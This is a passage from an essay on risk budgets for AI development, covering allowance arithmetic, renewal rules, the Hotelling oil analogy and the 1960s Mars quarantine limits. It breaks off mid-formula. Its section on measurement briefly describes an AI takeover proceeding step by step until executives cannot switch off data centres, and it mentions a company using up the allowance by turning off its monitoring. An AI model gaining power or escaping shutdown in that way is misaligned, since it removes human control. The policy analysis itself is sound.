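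Marginal estimates are easier to produce but can still be inaccurate. The philosopher Toby Ord published separate estimates of several existential risks over the next century, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they show only the right order of magnitude. If an estimate of 1 percent a draw could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the compounded total over 54 draws could be anywhere from about 16 to 81 percent. The three ways of counting in the alignment example differ by much less, from 33 to 54 percent. The guarantee behind adding doesn't cover errors in the estimates being added.

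## What is left of the allowance after surviving

Suppose an authority sets an allowance of 40 percent, companies take risks that total 25 percent, and no catastrophe happens. A company might argue that those risks should no longer count against the allowance because they harmed nobody.

If the original limit still holds, they do count, and the companies may take a further 20 percent. Let A be the allowance, P the total risk already taken and R the risk still to come, judged after surviving. The world gets through both with probability (1 − P) × (1 − R), which must be at least 1 − A:

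(1 − P) × (1 − R) ≥ 1 − A

The largest R that satisfies this is the remaining allowance:

R = (A − P)/(1 − P)

If the allowance A is 40 percent and the early risks P total 25 percent, the remaining allowance R is 0.15/0.75, or 20 percent. Simple subtraction gives 15 percent, which is too low. Out of 10,000 possible histories, 4,000 may end in catastrophe under the allowance. The early risks ended 2,500, so another 1,500 may end, which is 20 percent of the 7,500 that are left. An authority that allowed only a further 15 percent would stop at a total of 36.25 percent.

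The log account gives the same answer. It starts at 0.511, and the early risks use −ln 0.75, or 0.288. That leaves 0.223, or −ln 0.8, which covers a further risk of 20 percent.

| Total risk already taken | Simple subtraction | Remaining allowance | Log stock left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 0.511 |
| 10% | 30% | 33.3% | 0.405 |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 0.288 |
| 25% | 15% | 20% | 0.223 |
| 30% | 10% | 14.3% | 0.154 |
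| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Surviving does not restore any of the allowance already used. It may lower the estimated risk of later steps, which would make the remaining allowance last longer without increasing it.

### Execution risk

A robot that must keep its probability of failure below a limit needs to know, partway through a mission, how much danger still lies ahead. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived a measure of this called execution risk for robots that can't fully observe their surroundings. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, treat the simpler case where the robot can. They define execution risk as the probability of failing at some later step, given everything that has happened so far. If Eₜ is the execution risk before step t and rₜ is the risk of that step, then

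Eₜ = rₜ + (1 − rₜ) × (average of Eₜ₊₁ over the safe outcomes)

At each step, the robot either fails or survives and faces the remaining risk. Execution risk is zero at the end of the mission, so a planner can work backwards from there. If the last step carries a 20 percent risk and the one before it 25 percent, execution risk is 20 percent before the last step and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 40 percent, before both. When every safe outcome leaves the same execution risk, solving the equation for Eₜ₊₁ gives (Eₜ − rₜ)/(1 − rₜ), which has the same form as the remaining allowance.

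Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, use the recursion for self-driving cars and call the limit a risk budget. They also show that the execution risk at the start is the sum of the ex ante risks.

*Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kim, Thakker and Agha-mohammadi, 2019) assigns a failed mission a risk of 100 percent. Today's risk is then the average of tomorrow's possible risks, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the mission has a 25 percent chance of failing by tomorrow and a 75 percent chance of surviving with a remaining risk of 20 percent, so today's risk is 40 percent. A surviving mission's risk falls to 20 percent only because a failed mission's risk rises to 100 percent.

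The recursion restricts only the average over the surviving histories, so a plan that waits for a safety test, like the one that overdrew the log account, may be allowed more than 20 percent risk after a good result. Wang and Gros (2021) note in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* that a plan can meet the minimum chance of finishing safely at the start and still, through bad luck, reach a position where its chance is below that minimum.

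Planners also use execution risk to reject bad plans early. Santana and colleagues' algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of later risk and rejects a plan if even that estimate is too high. A plan that passes this kind of test may still exceed the limit, because, as *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) notes, meeting a necessary condition for staying within the limit does not guarantee that an action will do so.

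Ayton and Williams's algorithm checks each possible history separately, against a limit that can rise with the expected reward. If a plan takes high risks early to reach large rewards later, a history that ends in early failure has run a large risk and earned almost nothing, so it could make the whole plan fail the check. To avoid this, the algorithm scores failed histories as zero and raises the scores of safe ones to compensate. A safe history's score is the chance of failure along it divided by the chance of success. Under a fixed limit of 40 percent, the total risk along a safe history can be at most 28.6 percent, because 0.286/0.714 is 0.40. The check is fast, but it excludes many plans that the limit would allow.

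An AI allowance also lets a company take the full 40 percent risk in the first year and enjoy the benefits for decades. To stay within the limit, the survivors must then take no more risk, even though they have just seen a large gamble succeed.

### Keeping the original account

One rule is that the authority keeps deducting from its original allowance. The best argument for this rule is that the authority's original promise would otherwise be false. By announcing a limit of 40 percent, the authority told people that the whole programme had at least a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. That is true only if, after society survives a 25 percent risk, the authority would limit the remaining risk to 20 percent. People who accepted the programme in 2027 accepted all of its possible histories, including those in which catastrophe comes before 2035. Other governments may have restrained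 their own companies in return.

The rule becomes severe when the allowance is nearly used up. After a total risk of 39 percent, the remaining allowance is 1.6 percent. The authority would then have to refuse a training run with a 2 percent risk that it would have approved in the first year, even if the expected benefits were much greater than those of any earlier run.

An authority that keeps the original account can still change its plans. Wang and Gros prove that a controller can replan any number of times without breaking the original limit, as long as each new plan is at least as likely to finish safely as the old plan would be from the same position. The controller can always meet this condition by continuing with the old plan.

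If each review may replace the plan with a slightly less safe one, the first plan has to be safe enough to leave room for all the later losses. Suppose the allowance is 40 percent and there are nine reviews, each of which may reduce the chance of finishing safely by 1 percent of its value. The first plan can then have a total risk of at most 34.3 percent. If each review may reduce that chance by 5 percent of its value, the limit for the first plan falls to 4.8 percent.

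Sometimes every available option would exceed the remaining allowance. For example, researchers might discover that a widely used model is dangerous and that withdrawing it is dangerous too. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) describes a controller that may relax its limit in such a situation, but only as much as necessary. The paper leaves limits that cover a whole mission to future work. An AI authority could follow the same principle by permitting the least dangerous option, recording how far it exceeds the allowance and refusing every other risky step.

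### Granting a fresh allowance

The alternative is to start a new account. People who have survived the early risks can ask why they should give up a valuable technology because of dangers that are over. If their prospects are the same as those of a society just starting out, and a 40 percent risk was acceptable for that society, it seems acceptable for them too. People born since the start can add that they were never consulted about the original account.

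Under this rule, a society that has survived a 25 percent risk may take another 40 percent. Judged from the start, the total is

1 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 55 percent

A single renewal might be defensible, but the same argument would support the next one equally well. The table assumes that companies use each allowance in full before the authority renews it.

| Number of renewals | Total risk, judged from the start |
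|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 64.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 92.2% |
| 9 | 99.4% |

If the authority can renew the allowance without end, cumulative risk has no limit below 100 percent. The allowance then limits only the risk between renewals. With monthly renewals, it caps risk at 40 percent a month, and with a renewal after every step, it rules out only single steps above 40 percent.

Renewal also rewards companies for taking risks quickly. Under the original account, a company that uses its full 40 percent in the first month has nothing left for later. If the authority renews the allowance whenever it runs out, that company gets a new one in the second month, while a cautious company is still using its first.

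A renewal rule can still limit cumulative risk if the renewals shrink. Suppose the first log stock is 0.511 and each new one is half the size of the one before. The stocks never add up to more than 1.022, so the total risk never exceeds 64 percent. But then the authority has in effect set an allowance of 64 percent, and it should say so at the start.

### Commitment or bygone

Economics textbooks advise people to ignore sunk costs, which are costs they can't recover. Someone who sits through an opera they no longer want to see, because the ticket was expensive, is honouring a sunk cost. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* defines honouring a sunk cost as choosing one option when, with everything else the same, you would have chosen the other if you had not already paid. By that definition, an authority that keeps the original account honours a sunk risk, because after a total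 of 25 percent it refuses a 30 percent step that it would have allowed if the earlier steps had never happened.

However, the authority treats past risk as a reason to stop, unlike the opera-goer, who carries on because of past spending. The opera-goer's reasoning would support a renewal. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who suggests that people might reasonably want the sacrifices of others not to be in vain. A company could say that the public has already borne a 25 percent risk for cures that are now one training run away, and that stopping would waste that sacrifice.

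Two invented cases help to show that the authority's duty to stop depends on its promise. In the first, historians discover that a laboratory unknowingly ran a 25 percent risk in 2020, before the allowance began. The world survived that risk too, but the authority need not deduct it, because the promise covered only what came afterwards. In the second, everyone who relied on the promise openly agrees to a new limit. The authority may then start again, even though the past has not changed. Keeping the original account is therefore a way of keeping a commitment. If the authority went on deducting old risks after everyone had released it from the promise, it would be counting them merely because they had happened.

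The strength of the commitment depends on why the limit was set. Doody contrasts two people who buy the same opera ticket, one to make a reluctant future self go and the other only to have the option. A limit meant to restrain later officials when they are tempted is like the first person's ticket, and it serves no purpose if they can renew it at will. If the limit was a first guess, open to review, they have much less reason to stop just because the total has reached 40 percent.

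### Carrying out the plan

Even a binding promise needs a defence when breaking it has become attractive. Suppose an authority with a 40 percent allowance plans to take a 25 percent risk and then choose between two programmes, a modest one with a 20 percent risk and an ambitious one with greater benefits and a 30 percent risk. At the start it must plan on the modest programme, because 25 percent followed by 30 percent makes a total of 47.5 percent. If it survives the first risk and then counts only future risk, both programmes fall within the allowance and it prefers the ambitious one. It therefore abandons its own plan even though it has learned nothing new.

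Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that it can arise when people's preferences depart from expected utility theory, which values a gamble by weighting each outcome's value by its probability. It also requires people to ignore past risks when they choose again. The economist Mark Machina rejects that assumption. In a passage that Lotito quotes, he regards risk already borne as gone in the sense of "consumed", not irrelevant. This is close to what people mean when they call an allowance a stock.

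Someone who maximizes expected utility never has this conflict. Both programmes required surviving the first 25 percent risk, so having survived it can't change which of them is better. But such a person would have no reason to cap the total risk. They would take any step whose expected benefits outweighed the expected harm from catastrophe. The argument that past risks can no longer hurt anyone therefore supports judging each step this way, and gives no particular reason for a fresh 40 percent allowance.

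For people who do want a cap, Lotito describes three ways of handling the conflict, using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person would most like to try an addictive drug and stop while it is harmless, and would rather never start than become an addict. But once they have started, they will want to continue. A myopic person starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops as planned.

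A public that expects officials to keep renewing the allowance is in the sophisticated person's position. It has to compare endless renewals with never starting, and it may well refuse the first 40 percent. Supporters of AI development therefore have their own reason to want officials who keep the original account. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice, makes a similar argument about social rules in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993). He argues that people who treat rules only as useful maxims have to settle for a second-best outcome, and that they would gain from treating them as real constraints.

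But a promise can bring its benefit before it has to be kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle by Gregory Kavka about a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. By the afternoon the person already has the money, so drinking gains nothing. McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational person who did well to adopt the plan would still drink, but others find that conclusion completely implausible. If the authority's promise gained it only permission to begin, then stopping at 40 percent, like drinking the toxin, gains it nothing more.

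According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen requires that people be able to defend a plan both when they make it and when they carry it out. The authority can defend stopping if the promise still does some good, for example because other governments will keep their limits only as long as this one does. If nobody relies on the promise any more, the defence is much weaker.

Fear of later regret gives only limited support for keeping to the original allowance. The encyclopedia also describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who receives $10,000 each time he permanently increases an electric current through his body by an amount too small to feel. Each increase seems worthwhile, but together they end in agony. On Michael Bratman's theory of planning, he should choose a stopping point and keep to it, because he will otherwise regret going on. Repeatedly renewing a risk allowance looks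 similar, since each renewal seems reasonable but the total risk is unacceptable. However, the current builds up in the self-torturer's body, while a risk that people survive leaves no injury. Survivors of an extra gamble would have its benefits and little to regret, and human extinction would leave nobody to feel regret.

Later officials may not be resolute, so lawmakers could make renewal difficult. The encyclopedia describes a retirement scheme that charges a penalty for early withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. A law could similarly require a new vote and a waiting period before any renewal, and make the authority publish the total risk counted from the start. Voters in the example would then see the 55 percent total as well as the fresh 40 percent allowance.

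### A rolling window

As a compromise, the authority could cap the total risk taken in any ten-year span at 40 percent, so that each deduction returns to the account after ten years.

The best argument for a rolling window is that AI development may have no natural end. Once companies have used up a permanent allowance, it forbids even a risk of one in 10,000 a year forever. A rolling window lets low-risk activity continue, and assessors need to keep a record of only the last decade instead of a century. It also prevents companies from exploiting a fixed reset date. If the authority reset the allowance on a fixed date every ten years, companies could take a 40 percent risk in the last week of one decade and another 40 percent in the first week of the next, for a total risk of 64 percent within a fortnight. The rules for Mars missions also use moving time limits.

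Over long periods, however, a rolling window limits only the average rate of risk over each ten years. If companies use the allowance fully and evenly, the total grows as fast as it would with a fresh allowance every ten years. To keep the risk over an eighty-year lifetime within 40 percent, the ten-year limit would have to be about 6.2 percent.

It also matters whether the window looks forward or back. Suppose the authority instead requires each year that companies' plans for the next ten years carry no more than 40 percent risk. A company could plan to take 40 percent this year and nothing for the following nine, take the risk, and submit the same plan again next year. After ten years the total would be 99.4 percent, although every plan met the limit when the company submitted it. Ayton and Williams describe this general weakness of planners that look only a fixed distance ahead. Such planners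 can keep within a limit over that distance, but they ignore later actions and so can't guarantee that an acceptable plan will still exist. To prevent this, the authority has to count the risks that companies took in the past ten years, including those that did no harm.

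## Where the comparison with an oil reserve fails

An authority that keeps its original account treats past risk as used up, as a country treats oil it has already burned. The standard economic model of such reserves comes from Harold Hotelling, who asked in 1931 how quickly the owner of a mine or an oil field should sell a fixed stock, given that a unit sold today cannot be sold later.

The owner has to compare oil in the ground with money in the bank. Suppose a barrel sells for $60 and costs $20 to pump, so its net value is $40. At 5 percent interest, $40 becomes $42 in a year. If the owner expects a barrel to be worth more than $42 net next year, the oil should stay in the ground, and if less, the owner should sell now. Selling some in both years makes sense only if the net value next year is exactly $42, which means a price of $62. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give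 the rule in this form:

(yearly rise in price) ÷ (price − extraction cost) = discount rate

The discount rate is the rate at which the owner marks down later income, here 5 percent.

Much of this carries over to a risk allowance. A 40 percent allowance covers nine steps at 5 percent risk each, with a little left over. If companies propose twelve such steps, the authority must refuse three, and a run it approves this year may use up allowance that a more valuable run will need in 2034. The shadow price of the log account measures this loss, as Hotelling's net value does for a barrel of oil. The comparison is useful as long as the question is which risks are worth taking and when.

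### Storage

An oil company can pump oil in one year and sell it in another. Risk can't be stored this way, because the world bears the danger of a training run at the time of the run. Only permission to take risk can carry forward, and whether it does depends on the rules. Under the original account, unused permission carries forward, but under a rate ceiling, any left at the end of the month is lost.

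This difference does not undermine Hotelling's model. The owner in the model does not need tanks because oil left in the ground is already stored, and unused permission can take the place of that oil.

Companies can also keep the capability they gain. A single successful run may produce a model that earns money for years, but state risk builds up for as long as the model stays in use. Suppose training it carries a 5 percent risk, and the finished model adds a hazard of 0.02 a year. Training uses 0.051 of the log stock, and ten years of service use another 0.2, about four times as much. Even if nobody trained another model, this one would use up a 40 percent allowance after 23 years of service. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) similarly argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if the hazard depends only on the level of technology and is never zero, a society that stops advancing can't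 survive indefinitely.

An allowance with dangerous models in service is therefore like a reserve that leaks. Tannira and Bettencourt's general equation already has a term for a stock that grows by itself. That term is zero for oil and would be negative for a leaking allowance, so the comparison still holds once the term is changed.

Because the existing system's hazard keeps draining the stock, the best decision can be to take a new risk that reduces that hazard. Suppose a further training run with a 3 percent risk would produce a safer replacement, with a hazard of 0.005 a year instead of 0.02. The run uses 0.030 of the stock and then saves 0.015 a year. After about two years, the authority has more left than if it had refused the run. An oil company can't end up with more oil in the ground by pumping. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the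 rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero, partly because new technology can solve problems that old technology caused.

### What a unit costs

Pumping oil costs money, and leaving it in the ground is free. By contrast, a company pays nothing extra to make a training run more dangerous, but it has to pay for testing, monitoring and safety research to make it less dangerous.

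Suppose a company could cut the risk of a run from 5 to 4 percent by spending $200 million. That would save 0.0105 of the log stock. A hundredth of a unit would then be worth about $191 million to the company, the amount it would have to spend to do without it, with no extraction cost to subtract.

In Hotelling's formula this means setting the extraction cost to zero, so the unit's whole value has to rise at the interest rate. The price of the barrel had to rise by 3.3 percent to make waiting worthwhile, but the value of a $191 million permission would have to rise by 5 percent, to about $201 million. If safety techniques became cheaper every year, the permission might lose value instead. The company would then prefer to use its permission now and pay for safety later, unless later models were so dangerous that permission became more valuable anyway.

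Training runs are very expensive, mostly because of compute, but that expense is the price of capability, not risk. A company can use the same chips to train a stronger model, make it safer or serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The size of a company's computing bill is therefore a poor measure of how much of the allowance it is using.

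In Gan's scenarios, development can reach the same capability with very different amounts of cumulative hazard. The plan that starts with a year of safety research reaches the same capability as full-speed development with about a seventeenth of the cumulative hazard, even if the productivity of that research is only 69 percent of its fitted value. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If research productivity matches the fitted value, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and the loss falls to 4.1 percent.

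Customers lose services even with smaller reductions: the programme that cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent takes away the equivalent of about 2.1 months of average services, or roughly a day for each hundredth of a unit of hazard avoided.

Setting the extraction cost to zero changes only a term in Hotelling's model, but that cost gives oil owners a reason to stop pumping. When the price no longer covers it, they leave the remaining oil in the ground. A company pays no extraction cost when it uses its risk allowance, so it needs some other reason to stop.

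### Benefits that depend on survival

Selling a barrel of oil does not endanger the owner's later income, but when society as a whole takes a risk of extinction, it could lose everything that would have come afterwards. A 5 percent risk cuts the expected value of every later benefit by 5 percent, including benefits that have nothing to do with AI. A planner who accounts for this may leave part of the allowance unused, even if the planner values benefits in the distant future as much as benefits today.

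A two-period calculation shows this. Suppose that a planner cares about two decades, and that an ordinary decade is worth 100. At the start of each decade, the planner chooses how much risk to take. A catastrophe would come at once and destroy the value of that decade and any later one. If the world survives, each percentage point of risk adds 1.25 to the value of that decade. With risks p₁ and p₂, and no discounting, the expected value is

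(1 − p₁) × [100 + 125p₁ + (1 − p₂) × (100 + 125p₂)]

The second decade is simpler because nothing comes after it. Its expected value, (1 − p₂) × (100 + 125p₂), peaks at 101.25 when the risk is 10 percent. In the first decade, one percentage point of risk would add 1.25 if the world survived, but it would also add a 1 percent chance of losing about 201, an expected loss of 2.01. The planner therefore takes no risk in the first decade and 10 percent in the second, which leaves most of a 40 percent allowance unused.

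| Plan | Risk in first decade | Risk in second decade | Total risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| Best plan | 0% | 10% | 10% | 201.25 |
| Whole allowance, late | 0% | 40% | 40% | 190 |
| Whole allowance, evenly | 22.5% | 22.5% | 40% | 176 |
| Whole allowance, early | 40% | 0% | 40% | 150 |

Someone with 40 barrels of oil, each worth 1.25 after costs, would sell them all and gain 50. With the same figures for risk, every plan that uses the whole allowance does worse than taking no risk.

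The table assumes that the gains from the first decade's risk end with that decade. If society keeps the capability and enjoys the same gains again in the second decade, it makes sense to start earlier. The best plan is then to take about 8.6 percent in the first decade and 5.7 percent in the second, for a total of 13.8 percent. (This leaves out any state risk from keeping the capability.)

If the gains don't carry over, the planner wants to use the full 40 percent once each point of risk adds about 2.9 to the decade, instead of 1.25. The cap forces the planner to give something up only when the benefit per point is larger than that. When it is smaller, the last units of the allowance have no scarcity value, like oil that costs more to pump than it would sell for.

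The same reasoning leads back to Hotelling's rule. Let b be the benefit of using one more unit of hazard now, and let V be the expected value of everything still to come if the world survives. Using the unit brings b and puts V in danger, so its net value is b − V. The planner could also hold the unit back for a short time dt. With a hazard rate λ and a discount rate r, the world survives to use the unit with probability 1 − λdt, and the planner marks down its value by a further r × dt. If the planner is going to use some of the allowance at both times, the two choices must be equally good, so

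growth rate of (b − V) = r + λ

V takes the place of the extraction cost, and the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt likewise count the risk of dying before collecting a reward as a source of discounting. Even if r is zero, the net value of a unit has to rise at rate λ to make waiting worthwhile. If b is never greater than V, the planner takes no risk.

Dependence on survival therefore changes two terms in the model. The comparison with an oil reserve still holds, but these changes weaken its suggestion that an unused allowance is wasted.

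The companies in Gan's model of competition have this kind of payoff, which is the chance of survival multiplied by a discount factor and the expected value of success. The pace that maximizes their joint payoff takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk. It would use only about an eighth of the log stock of a 40 percent allowance, even though the model discounts the future by 3 percent a year. Competing companies go much faster, so an authority can't count on them to leave any of the allowance unused.

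V may also grow over time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner gives up more consumption for safety as society becomes richer, because extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall. Such a planner might use part of the allowance while society is relatively poor and never need the rest.

### Spending the whole allowance in a day

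Hotelling assumed that owners could move production freely from one year to another. Oil producers can't do this, according to research by Soren Anderson, Ryan Kellogg and Stephen Salant, summarized in NBER's *Oil Prices and Production* (2014). Using Texas data from 1990 to 2007, they found that a new well's output starts high, falls quickly and hardly depends on the price of oil. Underground pressure limits how fast oil can flow. Companies respond to prices by drilling more or fewer wells.

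In 1998 and 1999, for example, oil was very cheap, and futures markets implied that its price would rise faster than the interest rate. By Hotelling's rule, producers should have waited. But a producer who held oil back could not have pumped it all when the price peaked. It would have come out slowly over the well's remaining life, perhaps when prices were low again, so producing as much as possible could still make sense.

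No such pressure limits how fast a risk allowance can be used. In Gan's model, step risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a similar case, in which each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of catastrophe, regardless of how many others are under way. Doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk the same. Nine companies could start training runs on the same day, each with an independent 5 percent risk. If the danger came at once, they would use 90 percent of the log stock that day. A company that already had a dangerous model could use a lot of the allowance by turning off its monitoring, which would also save compute.

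Geology limits how fast oil can be extracted, but no similar limit applies to how fast a risk allowance is used, so the allowance fits Hotelling's original model better than oil does. The comparison with oil fails only for someone who expects a natural limit of this kind. An authority that wants to slow the use of the allowance has to impose a limit itself, such as a rate ceiling.

A company may need the limit more after a long pause. Oil left in the ground doesn't become easier to pump, but the AI Futures Project warns that computing power kept out of capability research under an international agreement could build up like "dry tinder" and lead to very fast development if the agreement collapsed. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that compute doubles every six months even during a pause. If a company paused its capability research for a year and then gave it the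 usual half of its compute, the company would cover the whole capability range in about 11 months instead of 18. After a two-year pause, it would need only 6.5 months. The AI Futures Project considers this a smaller problem for a purely American slowdown, which could last a year or so at most.

### Running out

An empty oil well stops producing whatever its owner or the government wants, but companies can keep taking risks after using up a risk allowance unless someone makes them stop. If they take a 5 percent risk every year, reach the limit at the end of year 10 and continue until the end of year 15, the total risk rises from 40 percent to 53.7 percent. Year 11 would most likely pass without a catastrophe, with AI more useful than ever.

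In Hotelling's model, companies physically can't sell more oil than the reserve contains. The limit on an AI risk allowance is a rule, much like a carbon budget, and it holds only if people enforce it. An economist can still use the model to ask how companies should spread their risks under a cap, but has to assume that the cap is enforced.

Present arrangements do little to bind developers. Gan notes that the accord signed at the White House in September 2026 has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse what it calls a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of the company's safety policy. Developers could abandon an allowance that relied on voluntary promises in the same way, probably just when it began to matter.

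Even a government with the power to stop companies would have to act before the allowance ran out. A ban on new training runs ends step risk, but models already in service keep adding state risk until the companies withdraw them. If those models add a hazard of 0.02 a year and withdrawing them safely takes six months, the government needs to keep 0.01 of the allowance in reserve.

The reserve would have to be much larger near the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, where the hazard rate reaches 1.20 a month. If half of that hazard is state risk, taking a week to shut the models down adds about 0.14 to the integrated hazard, which is more than a quarter of the original stock under a 40 percent allowance. An authority that waited until only a few hundredths remained would exceed the limit however quickly everyone obeyed.

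### No gauge

Oil companies don't know exactly how much oil they have either. *Optimal Resource Extraction under Distribution Learning and Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Hamilton–Jacobi Equations* (2026) studies a producer who knows only how likely different reserve sizes are. The producer can learn more from surveys, test drilling and production itself, since the reserve must have held at least as much oil as has been extracted.

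People can measure how much oil they extract from a reserve, but they have to estimate how much it held to begin with. The total of a risk allowance is known exactly because the authority chose it, but every amount deducted from it has to be estimated. When a training run ends safely, people still can't tell whether its risk was 1 percent or 10 percent.

If assessors consistently enter half the true hazard, a 40 percent account reaches zero when the true cumulative hazard is 1.022 and the true total risk is 64 percent. If they enter twice the true hazard, work stops when the true total risk is only 22.5 percent. An oil company whose meter showed half the true flow would discover the error when the well ran dry earlier than expected, but an AI authority might never discover its error.

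The errors may result from pressure or bias. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors to conclude that their AI systems are safe, and says it is hard to build an institution that can resist this. It also worries that a hostile government could use risk assessments against a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Rules about compute are easier to check, which is one reason the project would start with them.

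A model can account for errors in the recorded risk, just as models of oil account for uncertainty about the size of the reserve, so the lack of a gauge for risk does not by itself invalidate the comparison. But it makes enforcement much harder, because the authority would have to shut down a profitable industry based on an estimate that the companies dispute.

It may even be unclear whether the catastrophe has already happened. The AI Futures Project notes that an AI takeover would probably involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. One possible threshold is when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre. Another is the death of more than a billion people, which might come long after governments had lost the ability to intervene. The project prefers early thresholds, although it finds them vague and expects them to be harder to agree on. The authority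 needs to choose a threshold before it starts the account, because every calculation of the remaining allowance assumes the catastrophe has not yet happened.

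## An allowance is set by people: the case of Mars quarantine

An AI risk allowance of 40 percent exists only once an authority adopts it. Unlike the amount of oil in a field, it has no true value that people could estimate wrongly. Scientists had to choose a similar limit in the 1960s, when they decided how much risk of contaminating Mars the world's space programmes could take in total. They agreed on a number and divided it among nations and missions, but gave it up within about twenty years.

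### How COSPAR chose one in a thousand

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) is an international scientific body that advises countries on space exploration. In May 1964 it asked a small panel, meeting in Florence, how clean a spacecraft had to be before it went to Mars. A single microbe from Earth might ruin the search for life there. The panel calculated that a microbe dividing once a month, with no deaths, would have about as many descendants after eight years as there are bacteria on Earth.

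The panel's report, in COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*, calls the scientific case for sterility absolute, but bases the degree of sterilization on the members' judgement of acceptable risk, "so planetary exploration will not be impossibly difficult". The panel proposed that the chance of a lander carrying even one living microbe be below 1 in 10,000, and that the chance of an unsterilized flyby craft or orbiter accidentally hitting the planet be below 3 in 100,000. The members believed engineers could meet both limits with known methods.

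The limits came from a formula by Carl Sagan, an astronomer who sat on the panel, and the physicist Sidney Coleman. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), the goal was a 99.9 percent chance of finishing a large programme of biological experiments before contamination became likely, a figure the paper describes as a measure of "our commitment". Each member present then gave a best estimate of every other quantity in the formula, and the group discussed the results until it settled on a limit.

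Sagan and Coleman assumed 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. They also assumed that any microbe aboard a lander would get out, and that each microbe released on Mars had a 1 percent chance of contaminating the planet. On these assumptions, COSPAR's two limits roughly match the goal of one in a thousand. The landers add 60 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.006 percent. If every crash by an unsterilized craft contaminates Mars, the flybys and orbiters add 30 × 0.00003, or 0.09 percent. The total is 0.096 percent.

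In 1969 COSPAR adopted that total as its basic objective, limiting the probability of contaminating a planet to 1 in 1,000 during the "period of biological exploration". (Some NASA documents date the total to 1964 or 1966.) This limit applies to all missions together, whereas the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the chance that one lander has a microbe aboard. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, although the space lawyer Leslie Tennen, in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, treats the change as a tenfold change in the limit.

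### Shares for nations and missions

COSPAR gave each spacefaring nation a fraction of the total. The United States received 4.4 in 10,000 for each planet of biological interest, according to *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981), a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A NASA official then divided the American share among missions. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* lists some of these allocations, including 0.45 in 10,000 for the Mars probe Mariner 4 and 1 in 10,000 for each of the two Viking launches of 1975. The Vikings together took 45 percent of the American share for Mars. Engineers could divide a mission's allocation again, as Chamberlain did at JPL.

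A mission's allocation depended on how many others officials expected to follow. If they expected 40 American missions to Mars and divided the country's share evenly, each mission would get 1.1 in 100,000. If they expected only four, each would get 1.1 in 10,000, ten times as much, though neither the total nor the danger had changed. If 40 missions then flew under the looser allocation, the country might use ten times its share. Barengoltz and colleagues count this dependence on forecasts among the method's inherent weaknesses. An AI authority would have the same problem whenever it had to guess how many training runs were still to come.

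The length of the period, like the number of missions, was not settled. The 1964 panel had in mind about a decade of landings, while Sagan and Coleman counted missions and experiments. A 1967 study assumed 64 flights between 1966 and 2000. COSPAR's 1969 policy covered the twenty years from 1968 to 1988. By 1981 NASA planned no further exploration of Mars until the 1990s, so COSPAR's period would have ended before the next American mission arrived.

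COSPAR also had no legal power over the countries that shared the limit. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) reports that Soviet accounts described the Venus probe Venera 4 as sterilized, but that Americans had no evidence of anything beyond treating its surfaces and irradiating some parts. Americans also worried about flight paths. One method aims the whole craft at the planet, releases the lander and then steers the unsterilized main section away, so that section hits the planet if its engine fails. A safer method aims the craft to miss and redirects only the lander, but it is more complex and expensive.

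Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967), in *Planetary Contamination II*, argued that COSPAR's recommendations and American policy should change to take account of what the Soviet Union had done and was still doing. The argument has some merit, since care is wasted on a planet that is already contaminated. But it justifies relaxing precautions only slightly unless contamination is already likely. If there is a 10 percent chance that Soviet microbes have established themselves on Mars, 90 percent of the reason for American caution remains.

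### Estimates that changed by a factor of ten billion

To show that a mission was within its allocation, engineers multiplied a chain of factors. In the National Academies' version,

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

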